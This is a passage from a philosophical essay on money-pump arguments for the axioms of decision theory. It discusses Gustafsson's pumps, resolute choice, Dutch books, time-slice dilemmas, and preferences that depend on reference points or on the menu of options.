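| Declines, then swaps (half L4, half L1) | 5% | 50% | 45% | $2 |

At the start, she can see that the two swaps would cost her $2 without changing her chances of any prize. So she pays $1 to avoid them, although she could have kept the ticket for free by declining every offer.

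This tree has to link both halves of the Allais preferences, with one swap after heads, the other after tails, and both fees paid from the same funds. If she expected only the swap after heads, declining would give her an even chance of L4 less $2 or L2. That is no longer the same set of prizes at a higher fee, so the argument would give her no reason to pay. A person who chooses L1 over L2 one year and L4 over L3 the next, in unrelated situations, hasn't paid for anything she could have kept for free.

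The same tree works against a second famous violation, named after Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather have a ticket that wins $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than one that wins if it is black, but they prefer a ticket on black or yellow to one on red or yellow. Suppose someone with these preferences has a ticket that wins on red or yellow after heads, and on black after tails. Before the toss, her chance of winning is exactly one half, however many of the balls are black. The swaps she prefers would give her black or yellow after heads and red after tails, which would leave her chance at one half and, as before, only raise the fee she pays.

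Expected utility theory needs a stronger form of independence, which also forbids preferring A to B while being indifferent between ApC and BpC. Gustafsson deals with this case by souring A so slightly that the agent still prefers it to B. The agent prefers ApC to the lottery with the soured A and therefore, by transitivity, prefers BpC to that lottery too. The agent then has the preferences that the Independence Money Pump exploits.

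### Continuity

Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, violates continuity if she won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. In Gustafsson's Lexi-Pessimist Pump, she starts with a gamble that gives her two candy bars with probability *q* and kills her otherwise. She would pay some fixed amount, say 10 cents, to have the two bars for certain. She would pay it however close *q* is to 1, so the exploiter can make it as likely as he wants that she has paid for what she would have received anyway. The Lexi-Optimist Pump instead targets someone who would pay a fixed amount for any chance of a top prize, however small.

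Each of these pumps is a single paid swap, so nothing the agent receives has to carry over to another trade. Gustafsson's premises for continuity include neither backward induction nor Decision-Tree Separability. The exploiter needs only the freedom to set *q*. But the loss isn't certain, because even when *q* is 0.999999, there is one chance in a million that the 10 cents saved the agent's life.

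For this reason Gustafsson calls the argument "almost a money-pump argument". It requires a new principle, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for something one was arbitrarily likely to keep for free, and he isn't sure that this is as plausible as the principle behind the other pumps. He can't avoid it, however, because an agent can violate continuity but none of the other axioms without being open to a sure loss. One example is an agent who follows Stochastic Leximin, a rule that compares two lotteries by the worst outcome to which they give different probabilities.

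If the agent prefers life to death by an infinite amount, it isn't clear that she has made a mistake. Gustafsson replies that she would then pay any finite sum for the slightest improvement in her chances of survival, which he thinks is fanatical. He admits in a note that an infinite difference might justify this behaviour, and that his argument is compelling only if rational agents have no such preferences.

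The table compares the links in all these arguments.

| Axiom | Pump | What is linked | What is left without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Precaution Money Pump | Four offers for the same apple, each following a refusal, with payments from one purse | A preferential gap that doesn't require the agent to pay |
| Transitivity | A circle made with sourings or gambles, then the Upfront Money Pump | Offers that follow refusals; for gambles, also the agent's preferences in different events | With sourings, a circle that costs nothing; with gambles, perhaps no circle |
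| Independence | Independence Money Pump | A chance event, what it gives the agent, and an offer to exchange exactly that | A lottery the agent keeps for free |
| Independence (Allais preferences) | Constant-Outcomes Money Pump | Both pairs of lotteries, through one coin toss and one purse | Two separate choices, neither of which costs anything |
| Continuity | Lexi-Optimist and Lexi-Pessimist Pumps | Nothing, since there is only one trade | The whole argument, but without a sure loss |

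The argument for continuity still depends on links indirectly, because Gustafsson uses the other three axioms to rule out some ways of violating continuity.

### Premises that no pump supports

Several premises in these arguments are not about trading. All the arguments for transitivity and independence assume that someone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a little for it. The argument for completeness assumes that if a preferential gap between two options remains when a small cost is added to one, it would also remain if some cost were added to the other instead.

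Three further premises are dominance principles, on which one gamble is better than another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. The first, used in the argument from the three coffee tickets, compares the tickets colour by colour. The second, used against the Allais preferences, compares gambles that offer the same chances of the same prizes at different fees. The third, used to support the stronger form of independence, is that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse. Gustafsson has no money pump against people who reject these principles. He argues instead that even a cautious person can accept the last two, and points out that Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle of the same kind.

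The principle behind the coffee tickets is more controversial because it is close to independence itself. Gustafsson uses it to defend transitivity, then uses transitivity to defend the stronger form of independence, so he may seem to be assuming part of what he wants to prove. He answers that his argument against the Allais and Ellsberg preferences, the main counterexamples to the principle, doesn't use transitivity. This removes the main objections to the principle, but the principle still has no money pump of its own.

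### Sticking to a plan

The pumps for the first three axioms all assume Decision-Tree Separability, which requires the agent to ignore options that are no longer open to her. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that she could instead look at the whole tree, choose a plan and remember it. Such an agent can use the links between the trades to defend herself. In the Upfront Money Pump, for example, the professor could plan to decline every offer and keep contract A.

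Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions, which differ mainly in what happens when it is time to carry out the plan. At the third node, the professor can keep A or swap it for C, and he prefers C.

In one version the professor keeps A even though he prefers C. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because that preference already takes account of everything the professor cares about. A defender could reply that the plan leaves the professor better off than he would have been without it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but at the third node the alternative to following it is C, which the professor prefers.

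In another version, adopting the plan changes the professor's preferences, so he no longer wants C. This saves his money, but Gustafsson counts it as a success for the money-pump argument, since the professor had to give up his circular preferences to escape. In a third version, the professor can't depart from the plan once he has adopted it. Gustafsson finds this an implausible view of what people can do. He adds that binding oneself, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, is an extra option that the original tree doesn't contain. If we add it to the tree, we can also make it too expensive to be worth choosing.

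Two more versions give the professor a preference for keeping to his plans, or for not being pumped. Gustafsson says that if this is a separate, second-order preference, it should already be part of the professor's overall preferences. If it is part of them, then "C after abandoning my plan" is a different outcome from C, and the original tree may no longer be possible. Resoluteness then breaks a link, because the contract the professor receives at one node is no longer the same good as the contract he would receive at another. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about an abandoned plan, or a lost chance to keep something for free, for its own sake. He acknowledges that this claim about what people may reasonably want goes beyond purely formal decision theory. The sixth version matters mainly for preferential gaps.

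### Two standards of success

According to Gustafsson, Johanna Thoma objects that money-pump arguments judge an agent by two different standards. An agent meets the first standard if at each moment she brings about what she then most prefers among the things still open to her. This standard supports backward induction. She meets the second if she satisfies the preferences she had at the start over everything that was open to her then. That standard supports the complaint that she should have kept her ticket for free. Thoma argues that neither standard supports both steps of the argument.

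The two standards conflict in the Independence Money Pump. Once the gambler's ticket has won, she should take the million under the first standard, because she prefers it to the coin toss, but she should keep the coin toss under the second, because at the start she preferred the lottery that contained it.

Gustafsson replies that we can accept both standards, because they never conflict for an agent who obeys expected utility theory. He concludes that if the gambler is forced to violate one of them, her preferences are irrational. He also notes that his own principle, that one shouldn't knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, is weaker than the assumption Thoma criticizes. His reply shows that an agent can satisfy both standards, but it doesn't explain why she must. A gambler who accepts only the first can say that paying $100 was the best she could do, given what she would choose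 later, while one who accepts only the second can turn down the million and keep her $100.

### Never taking something worse than what one has turned down

The professor and the gambler can escape only by refusing swaps they prefer or by changing their preferences. The shopper with the apple doesn't have to do either. Defenders of incomplete preferences have proposed that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down.

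If she swaps the apple for the orange, the policy stops her from later accepting the apple less a cent. In the Precaution Money Pump, it stops her from taking the orange less a cent at the fourth offer, because she has already turned down the orange. So she knows that she will keep the apple if she refuses every offer. Whether she takes or refuses the orange at the third offer, she pays nothing.

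The policy never makes such a shopper act against her preferences if she knows what offers are coming, thinks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because she likes it less than X. Following the policy would go against her preferences only if she liked Z less than Y. By transitivity, she would then also like Z less than X, so everything she could get by turning down X would be worse than X. If she had thought ahead, she would not have turned it down.

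The professor can't use this proof, because his preferences aren't transitive. At the third node of the Upfront Money Pump, the policy forbids him to take C, because he has turned down B and prefers B to C. That leaves A, and he prefers C to A. The policy also doesn't help the gambler. She can take the million without breaking it, because she has turned down only her ticket less $100 and can prefer a certain million to that.

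Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, the sixth version of resolute choice, on which an agent follows her plan as long as she doesn't prefer to depart from it. He agrees that this never requires her to act against a preference, but he doesn't think rationality requires her to follow the rule. At the fourth offer, the shopper has no preference between the apple and the orange less a cent, and she can no longer get the orange without paying. So he thinks it would not be irrational for her to take the orange less a cent, and a cautious shopper has to allow for this.

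His reply depends on Decision-Tree Separability. If what the shopper has turned down can be a reason for her choice now, taking the orange less a cent may be irrational, and the pump fails at the fourth offer. But the shopper can defend herself without rejecting the principle. She can follow the policy out of habit, and know that she does, without believing that it would be irrational to break it. As Gustafsson says, the policy conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if we treat it as a requirement of rationality.

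In that case she knows that she will not take the orange less a cent, yet caution still requires her to pay a cent to avoid the risk. Gustafsson accepts this consequence because his argument for caution does not depend on what she expects to do. This seems the weakest point in his defence of completeness. Paying to guard against a choice she is certain she won't make looks like a worse mistake than having a preferential gap, and a seller earns nothing from a shopper with this habit.

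The policy requires her to keep track of the links herself. If she forgets that she turned down the orange, or doesn't realize that the fruit in the fourth offer is the same orange at a higher price, she can't use the policy to refuse it.

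## Whether an exploiter who never appears still matters

The shopper needs her policy only if a fruit seller makes her the four offers, and few people will ever meet such a seller. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes David Lewis's remark about Dutch books that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". Lewis also remarked that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business with him, but he still thought that people open to a Dutch book were irrational. Whether he was right depends partly on what it means for the trades to be missing.

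### Unlikely, absent and impossible trades

Linked trades may be unlikely, as when the professor thinks that one dean in ten thousand would try to pump him. They may never happen, whatever he expects, because nobody will ever make him the offers. Or they may be impossible, because the outcomes he ranks couldn't occur in the order the decision tree requires.

Gustafsson relies on a premise he calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. According to this principle, if certain preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in one possible situation, then rationality rules out those preferences in all possible situations.

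In the Upfront Money Pump, backward induction requires the professor to pay. But paying violates what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability, which forbids knowingly paying for something one could have kept by refusing all of an exploiter's offers. Given his preferences, he must therefore violate one of these two requirements. By the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, those preferences are irrational in every situation, even where no one tries to exploit him.

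This reasoning doesn't depend on how often the situation comes up, or whether it ever does. The professor can escape the conclusion only if the situation is impossible, so Gustafsson concedes that the assumption that it is possible "is substantial". A university rule against swapping contracts would not make the situation impossible, because the university could have had a different rule. It might be impossible if an option consisted partly in having turned down some particular alternative, because then nobody could offer that option alongside anything else.

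He discusses a stranger example from population ethics. In the first of three possible worlds, many people have excellent lives. The second contains the same people with the same lives, plus many others whose lives are only just good. The third contains everyone in the second, but all their lives are barely worth living. These lives are still slightly better than the worst lives in the second, so total well-being is higher. Many people prefer the first world to the third, the third to the second, and the second to the first, so their preferences are circular.

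If a person could have come into existence only through the exact chain of causes that produced them, an exploiter could not use the Upfront Money Pump on these preferences. The agent would reach the second and third worlds by accepting different offers, so different chains of causes would produce the extra people in each world, and the extra people in one would not be the same as those in the other.

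Gustafsson rejects this view of origins. He thinks that what is essential to a person should not depend on the direction of time, so if people's origins were essential, the way they die would be too, which is implausible. Someone could deny this symmetry, since many of us think we could have died differently but could not have had different parents. But the pump is impossible only if every detail of a person's causal history is essential, and that is much harder to believe than that their parents are.

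### No rational luck

Gustafsson defends the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability by saying there is no rational luck. The phrase echoes Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel's discussion in the 1970s of "moral luck", the idea that how we should judge people morally can depend on things they don't control. Suppose two professors have the same circular preferences, but only one works for the scheming dean. It would be odd to call that professor irrational and the other rational when they differ only in their employer.

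Christensen's *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996) makes a similar point about credences. He does not regard being open to a Dutch book as a real practical liability, because no clever bookie both knows his degrees of belief and can force him to bet. He then imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. No bookie could ever get them to bet, but if any of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", something would surely be wrong with their beliefs.

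According to Gustafsson, Richard Pettigrew objected in 2020 that an agent may think she is unlikely ever to face an exploiter's set-up. This is a strong objection if the reason to avoid circular preferences is that they cost money. A professor who sees one chance in a million of losing $20 has an expected loss of one five-hundredth of a cent, and the time he would need to reconsider his preferences is worth more than that. Gustafsson replies that he isn't trying to show that orderly preferences are useful. He gives the same answer to Derek Parfit, who pointed out that circular preferences may also have good effects.

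So the argument depends heavily on the principle, and the thought about luck supports only part of it. That thought implies that the two professors are equally rational, but not that both are irrational. One could say instead that neither man's preferences are at fault, and that the dean's victim can't meet every requirement whatever he does. To rule this out, Gustafsson needs the stronger claim that rational preferences never put an agent in such a predicament, in any possible situation. Someone who thinks that even a rational person can face a dilemma has no reason to accept that claim.

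A principle that covers every possible situation might also imply that some preferences are irrational when nobody thinks they are. Suppose a woman can add a dollar to her prize as many times as she likes, but has to stop before she can collect it. Whenever she stops, she could have had a dollar more. If it were always irrational to take less than one could have had, she would be irrational whatever she did, merely because she prefers more money to less.

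Gustafsson acknowledges that clearly rational preferences would fail such a test in some cases with infinitely many trades. This is one reason his Principle of Unexploitability applies only to people who could have kept what they had by walking away from an exploiter. The woman with the growing prize would get nothing by walking away, so the principle doesn't apply to her. The exploiter never has to exist, but Gustafsson still needs to mention him to say which losses count.

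Rabinowicz, who designed the money pump with repeated offers, questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. He compares circular preferences with violations of Reflection, the principle that, roughly, you should trust the credences you expect to have in the future. Christensen points out that violating Reflection can be reasonable, for instance if you expect to take a drug that will distort your judgment. Yet a bookie who trades with you both before and after you take the drug may be able to guarantee that you lose. Gustafsson can reply that the bookie profits from a change of mind, while the professor's preferences stay the same throughout. This seems fair, but it means that a possible sure loss is evidence of irrationality only if the agent's attitudes stay fixed.

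### The loss as a symptom

If the agent need not actually lose money, we have to say what else is wrong with her. Ramsey wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, his choice would depend on the precise form in which he was offered his options, "which would be absurd". Brian Skyrms took this to be the real point of the Dutch book, and *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) develops the idea. Armendt treats the betting as a dramatization of what he calls divided-mind inconsistency, which is evaluating the same thing in two different choice-guiding ways at once. The bookie merely exploits this inconsistency by selling the agent the thing at her higher price and buying it back at her lower one.

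Suppose a woman would pay 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a die shows five, and 20 cents for a similar bet on six. But she would pay only 30 cents for a single bet that pays $1 if the die shows five or six. The first two bets together pay exactly what the third pays. If she values the pair at 40 cents, she values the same payoff at both 40 cents and 30 cents.

But she might not think so. She could value each small bet at 20 cents on its own and the pair at 30 cents, and still give the pair the same value under either description. Armendt admits that no principle of consistency forces the value of a pair to equal the sum of the values of its parts. So even without a bookie, we need the package principle, or something like it, to show that she has a divided mind, and we still have to justify adding up the values of the bets.

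Armendt answers an objection to the Dutch-book story that also bears on money pumps. Making several bets takes time, so perhaps the agent changes her mind between them. He replies that beliefs do last from one moment to the next, and that we can imagine them lasting long enough for the bookie to make all the bets. Nobody has to prove that they always last that long, because the story is only meant to illustrate a fault in beliefs the agent holds at one time.

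Christensen agrees that the loss is a symptom, but he thinks Skyrms and Armendt have misdiagnosed it. They locate the fault in how the agent values bets, which makes it a fault in her preferences, when it was supposed to be a fault in her beliefs. Their reading would be reasonable if having a certain credence necessarily involved having certain betting preferences, but Christensen sees no reason why that connection could not fail. A high credence in P is also normally connected to a high credence in "P or Q", and the whole debate assumes that this connection can fail.

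He proposes instead that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair. Other things being equal, someone with a credence of two thirds in P should consider a bet on P at two to one fair, even if she dislikes risk and would never take it. If someone could use a set of odds to guarantee another person's loss, and could work this out without knowing anything about the world, something is wrong with the odds. If one person's beliefs sanction all of those odds, her beliefs are flawed too.

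In this version, the bets are linked because a single person holds all the beliefs behind them. This gives the right result for the two customers who bet on rain and on dry weather, since neither customer's beliefs sanction both bets. Christensen doesn't derive his second step from anything more basic, so someone who rejects the package principle could ask why odds that are fair one at a time must also be fair as a set. He says his argument is nothing like a knock-down proof.

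### Whether to blame the credences

In *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, Pettigrew (2019) doubts that we can infer faulty attitudes from bad choices at all. His example is Joachim, who has credence 0.6 that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 0.3 that she is an astrophysicist. Joachim will pay £50 for a bet that pays £100 if she is both, and will sell for £40 a bet that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist. He loses at least £10 whatever is true of Sarah.

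Pettigrew asks how Joachim's credences are supposed to lead to these bets. If the credences only make each bet very likely, a sure loss can be rare even when a bookie is present. He imagines someone with credences in 1,000 statements, exactly one of which is true. Each credence is 1/1,001, so they add up to slightly less than 1. If each has an independent 99 per cent chance of leading to the bet it supports, the person will make all 1,000 bets needed for a sure loss only about once in 23,000 attempts.

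Even when the loss does occur, the fault may lie in how the person responds to his credences rather than in the credences themselves. Pettigrew compares him to someone who responds to falling in love by eating only leaves and mud for a week. We would not call the love irrational just because the diet is.

We might say instead that rationality requires Joachim to bet as his credences suggest. Pettigrew thinks the argument then defeats itself. If it succeeds, Joachim's credences are irrational, so rationality requires him to correct them and bet according to the corrected ones. It never required him to make the losing bets, so the first premise was false. Pettigrew believes the same problem affects money pumps, with preferences in place of credences.

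This seems to me the wrong way to read the requirement, at least for money pumps. 

A defender can take it to forbid the combination of having certain preferences and refusing to act on them. The professor can obey by changing his preferences, and then nothing requires him to pay the dean. As long as he keeps them, he must either refuse to act on them or pay for what he could have kept for free. That is enough for the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, but it doesn't explain why the preferences are at fault when he could also stop acting on them.

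### One choice among three jobs

Circular preferences are harder to see as a divided mind, because the professor never has to put two different values on the same contract. His preferences are circular however anyone describes the contracts. In a 2013 paper that Levy discusses, Gustafsson looked for the fault in a single choice. He returned to the first argument Davidson and his co-authors gave, that whichever of the three jobs Mr. S. takes, he would rather have another.

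The usual replies to the money pump are that Mr. S. can look ahead, or can decide in advance to avoid a losing series of trades. When he has only one choice to make, there is nothing to look ahead to and no series to avoid, but he still can't make a choice that satisfies him. Gustafsson drew a new conclusion from this argument, that these replies are irrelevant because the exploiter had only ever been a vivid way of showing what was wrong with Mr. S.'s preferences.

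Levy replies that we know only how Mr. S. ranks the jobs in pairs, which doesn't settle how he ranks them when all three are available. Gustafsson had argued that we don't need to know what Mr. S. would choose from the three, since we can stipulate that he must choose something, and any choice would be worse than some alternative. But as Levy points out, the stipulation guarantees only that Mr. S. chooses. To call his choice worse, we have to assume that his preferences between pairs still apply when all three jobs are available.

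An exploiter who never appears sometimes doesn't matter. Levy borrows John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would seem cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. If all three are possible, Maurice can happily go to Rome, which will seem cultured.

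One could object that Maurice's preferences aren't circular, since staying at home is a different option when it looks cowardly. Levy therefore adds a case in which the agent sees no important difference between C as an alternative to A and C as an alternative to B. Her preferences are circular, but she may still regard C differently when both A and B are available, and so be content to choose A.

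This second case is less convincing than Maurice's. If it makes no difference to her whether she turns down A or B, it is hard to see why turning down both should matter, and Levy gives no reason. He shows that the argument needs an extra premise, that preferences between two options carry over to a choice among three, but he doesn't show that someone like her would be reasonable to reject that premise.

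One can also resist the argument by appealing to the rule that the naive professor used in the standard pump. It allows him to choose any of A, B and C, although he prefers another option to each. If that rule is acceptable, preferring another option does not make a choice irrational. Gustafsson himself was more cautious by 2022. He wrote that regretting any choice from the three "may be a sign of irrationality in itself", but based his case on sequences of offers.

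### Judging preferences and predicting change

These are all arguments about what is rational, and philosophers are still producing new ones. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that people with preferences like Ellsberg's will, under general conditions, give up for no gain what they could have kept for free. Finding no exploiters would not refute a claim of this kind.

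The prediction that losses will push people, firms or AI systems towards consistency, however, requires linked trades to actually occur, and often enough for the losses to add up. A professor who loses $20 once in a thirty-year career may never notice, and he is unlikely to lose his job to a colleague with more consistent preferences. The losses must also be large compared with whatever the agent gains from its inconsistent preferences, so Parfit's point that such preferences can have good effects is relevant again.

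The size of the payments matters for the same reason. Gustafsson discusses Etchart's suggestion that exploiters would compete and drive down the price of each trade. He replies that each exploiter would make less profit but the victims would still lose their money. This reply is sufficient for an argument about rationality, which only needs the victim to pay a cent for something they could have kept for free. But if competition reduced the dean's fee from $20 to a cent, the professor would have much less reason to change.

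A loss also doesn't have to make an agent more consistent. After paying his first bribe, Mr. S. could remove the circle from his preferences, but he could instead follow Lewis's advice and refuse to do business with the department head. Refusing would protect his money just as well, and his preferences among the jobs would still be circular.

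## Preferences that change with the context, the menu or the wording

Mr. S. ranks his three jobs in a circle. A simpler inconsistency is to prefer one of two options in one place and the other option elsewhere. Suppose an accountant has a voucher for a week's holiday in August, either in Athens (A) or in Bergen (B). She prefers Athens when she is at work and Bergen when she is at home, and in each place she would pay a little more than $1 to get the one she prefers. A trader with one stall near the accountant's office and another near her home charges $1 to exchange either voucher for the other.

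She leaves home on Monday with the Bergen voucher, swaps it for the Athens voucher at work, and swaps back in the evening. She now has the voucher she started with and is $2 poorer. The trader also has the voucher he started with, and he can repeat both trades on Tuesday.

The trader profits because she carries the voucher and her money from one stall to the other. Suppose instead that she chooses a destination for an office trip while at work and one for a family holiday while at home, and that neither booking can replace the other. She wants Athens for the office trip and Bergen for the holiday. If she starts with the wrong booking, she pays $1 once to switch to the one she prefers. After that the trader has nothing to sell her, although her preferences still reverse twice a day.

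It also matters that she doesn't use the vouchers in the meantime. They are worth nothing to her until August, so she gets nothing for her money. If A were a quiet keyboard and B a noisy one, $2 a day would get her the keyboard she prefers in each place, quiet at the office and noisy at home.

### Paying to bind oneself

An accountant who foresees that her preference will switch won't pay to swap back and forth. If she knows she will pass the stall near her home last, she knows she would swap Athens back for Bergen there. So she declines the swap at work, keeps her Bergen voucher and pays nothing.

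But the trader can exploit her foresight. Suppose it is Friday afternoon, and she is at work with the Athens voucher. The trader tells her that he will be outside her home that evening and will swap it for a Bergen voucher for free. He offers to stamp the Athens voucher now, for $1, so that no one can exchange it.

| What she does | Ends with | Rank by her work preferences | Rank by her home preferences |
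|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the stamp, refuses the swap at home | Athens | 1st | 2nd |
| Pays for the stamp | Athens less $1 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Declines the stamp, accepts the swap at home | Bergen | 3rd | 1st |

She knows that she would accept the swap at home, so at work she is choosing between Athens less $1 and Bergen. She pays the $1 and keeps Athens. But both at work and at home, she prefers Athens for free to Athens less $1, and she could have had it for free by declining both offers.

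This is the Upfront Money Pump with one fewer offer, and she can avoid it in similar ways. If she thinks the trader won't come on Friday evening, she has no reason to pay. She could also leave the voucher in her desk, which would cost nothing and stop her from trading it away when her preferences change at home.

### Why Gustafsson's pumps don't cover her

The accountant cannot prefer A to B and B to A at the same time because, as Gustafsson notes, the definition of preference rules out such a two-step cycle. So either her preferences change on the way home or the options do.

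If her preferences change, she violates none of the axioms, because she has one orderly ranking of the two holidays at work and another at home. Gustafsson stipulates that the agents in his decision trees have the same preferences at every node, so his pumps don't apply to her directly. The stipulation is partly a reply to critics who say that people must be allowed to change their minds. He agrees that changing one's mind doesn't seem irrational but, as before, counts it as a success for his argument if the professor has to do it to escape the pump.

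That reply is hard to use against the accountant. She could escape by giving up either her work preference or her home preference, and neither is faulty on its own.

### Two selves and two prisoners

Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, compares people like her to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. Most philosophers don't conclude from this that either prisoner is irrational. Hedden thinks we should say the same about the "time-slices" of one person, meaning the person as she is at each moment.

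One of his examples is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. The young man wants to sign whether or not his older self will give, since his gift will either help the left or cancel a gift to the right. The older man likewise wants to give whether or not his younger self signed. Together they spend the whole inheritance on two gifts that cancel out, though both would have preferred neither gift to both.

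Hedden argues that the nobleman need not have done anything irrational. What a person rationally ought to do at a given time depends on her options then, and in his view these are only the decisions she can make at that time. No such decision covers two gifts made forty years apart. Each gift can result from a rational decision, and there is no further decision to criticize. If the young nobleman could settle what his older self would do, and knew it, he should use that power. The accountant lacks this power over her evening self, but she can get it by paying the trader $1 for his stamp.

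Gustafsson replies that a Prisoner's Dilemma requires players with different preferences. In his decision trees all the time-slices have the same preferences, so we would expect them to avoid an outcome if they could reach another that they all prefer. He adds that they act one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did, so they shouldn't have trouble coordinating.

This reply doesn't work against the accountant. Her work self and her home self want different holidays, just as the two prisoners want different outcomes. Knowing the order of events doesn't help her either. She pays for the stamp because she knows what she would do later. If we don't blame the prisoners, her loss alone gives us no reason to blame her.

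It may be silly to change one's mind about a holiday every time one takes the train, but the sure loss doesn't show that it is. The nobleman loses money in the same way, though his change of mind takes decades and may rest on good reasons. Appealing to Gustafsson's principle that rational preferences never force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality doesn't help either. If we applied it to all the preferences a person has over a lifetime, it might imply that anyone who foresees a change of heart is irrational.

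Her two selves would both gain by cooperating, since both prefer Athens for free to Athens less $1. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* connects problems of this kind with team reasoning, in which each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". An accountant who thought of her selves as a team could decline the stamp and then refuse Bergen. But the home self moves last, after the work self has already saved the dollar, and would have to give up the holiday it prefers. It has a reason to do that only if it already cares about the team.

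### Trades that change the preferences behind them

The trader has to wait for the accountant to go home. If her preferences depended on what she owned, each swap could itself create the preference he needed for the next one.

People's preferences seem to depend on what they own. In a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, some people received a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, and a few minutes later each person could swap their item for the other. People were markedly more likely to prefer the item they had been given. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, review this and similar evidence and describe preferences as depending on a "reference point", which may be what a person currently owns or is used to consuming.

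No trader can profit from the pattern Knetsch found. Someone who prefers the mug when she has the mug, and the chocolate when she has the chocolate, refuses both swaps. Surveys and experiments also find that people often demand several times as much money to give something up as they would pay to get it. A trader would have to sell to them at the lower price and buy back at the higher one, which would lose money. Munro and Sugden point out that attachment to what one has is the exact opposite of a two-step circle. The accountant, by contrast, can be exploited because in each place she prefers the voucher she doesn't have.

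However, Munro and Sugden show that longer circles are possible under Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1991 theory, the leading theory of reference-dependent preferences. In Munro and Sugden's example, retold here with mugs and chocolate bars, a woman values each bundle by adding up her gains and losses relative to what she currently has.

| Change from what she has | Value for mugs | Value for bars |
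|---|---|---|
| Two more | +13 | +17 |
| One more | +12 | +9 |
| One fewer | −13 | −10 |
| Two fewer | −14 | −18 |

For both goods, a loss hurts her more than an equal gain pleases her. But losing a second mug adds only 1 to the pain of losing the first. We can use these numbers to calculate what each bundle is worth to her from each starting point.

| She has | Value of 1 mug, 3 bars | Value of 2 mugs, 2 bars | Value of 3 mugs, 1 bar |
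|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mug, 3 bars | 0 | +2 | −5 |
| 2 mugs, 2 bars | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 mugs, 1 bar | +3 | −4 | 0 |

Every row is an orderly ranking. But if she starts with one mug and three bars, she will swap a bar for a mug, then another bar for another mug, and then two mugs for two bars. She then has one mug and three bars again, and a trader could charge a small fee for each swap.

He relies on her getting used to each new bundle without expecting to. If she knew the plan and how her preferences would change, she could stop after the first swap, because going on would lead back to the original bundle, which by then is worth −4 to her. Munro and Sugden cite evidence from George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler that people sometimes fail to predict such changes. How long the trader has to wait depends on what sets the reference point. If it is what she owns, a few minutes may be enough, but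 if it is what she is used to consuming, he has to wait for a new habit to form.

Munro and Sugden doubt that such circles are a normal part of behaviour, and they knew of no evidence for the kind Tversky and Kahneman's theory permits. Their own theory rules circles out by assuming that if a series of acceptable swaps leads from one bundle to another, a person who has the second does not strictly prefer the first. They argue that people's reluctance to give up what they have would discourage every swap in a circle. This plausibly explains why such pumps would be rare, but it is a claim about psychology and doesn't show that the woman with the mugs, whose ranking is orderly at every moment, is irrational.

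### Choices that depend on the menu

In other cases the preferences may be stable while the options change. The economist Amartya Sen describes a guest who chooses between two pieces of fruit, knowing that her host will have the other. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one, so her choices seem to form a circle.

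They no longer do once we include what the host gets.

| Fruit on offer | What she chooses | What she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Big apple and orange | Big apple for her, orange for the host | Orange for her, big apple for the host |
| Orange and small apple | Orange for her, small apple for the host | Small apple for her, orange for the host |
| Small apple and big apple | Small apple for her, big apple for the host | Big apple for her, small apple for the host |

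The six outcomes in the table are all different, so what she receives in one choice is never what she gives up in another, and a trader can't link the three choices. If he met her alone in the street, she would have no reason to be polite and would presumably keep the big apple.

In another of Sen's examples, a guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes an apple if there are two. A host might try to exploit her by selling her one of two apples for a cent and then removing the other, hoping she will return hers for nothing. But she objects to taking the last apple, and there were two when she took hers.

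Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences form a circle. He thinks staying at home is cowardly when the only alternative is mountaineering. If we treat that as a different option from staying at home when the only alternative is Rome, the circle disappears. His ranking is then staying at home when the alternative is Rome, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and last, staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering.

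Suppose a trader tries the Upfront Money Pump on Maurice, who is at home. The trader invites him to pay $1 to stay there and hear no more offers. If Maurice declines, the trader will offer him Rome, and if he declines that, mountaineering. Maurice predicts that he would accept Rome. If he would feel like a coward for staying at home when mountaineering was one of the later offers, he prefers Rome, so he declines to pay and goes there. If he wouldn't, he pays $1 and stays at home with a clear conscience. He could not have stayed at home with a clear conscience for free, because refusing every offer would mean turning down mountaineering directly.

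### When two outcomes count as one

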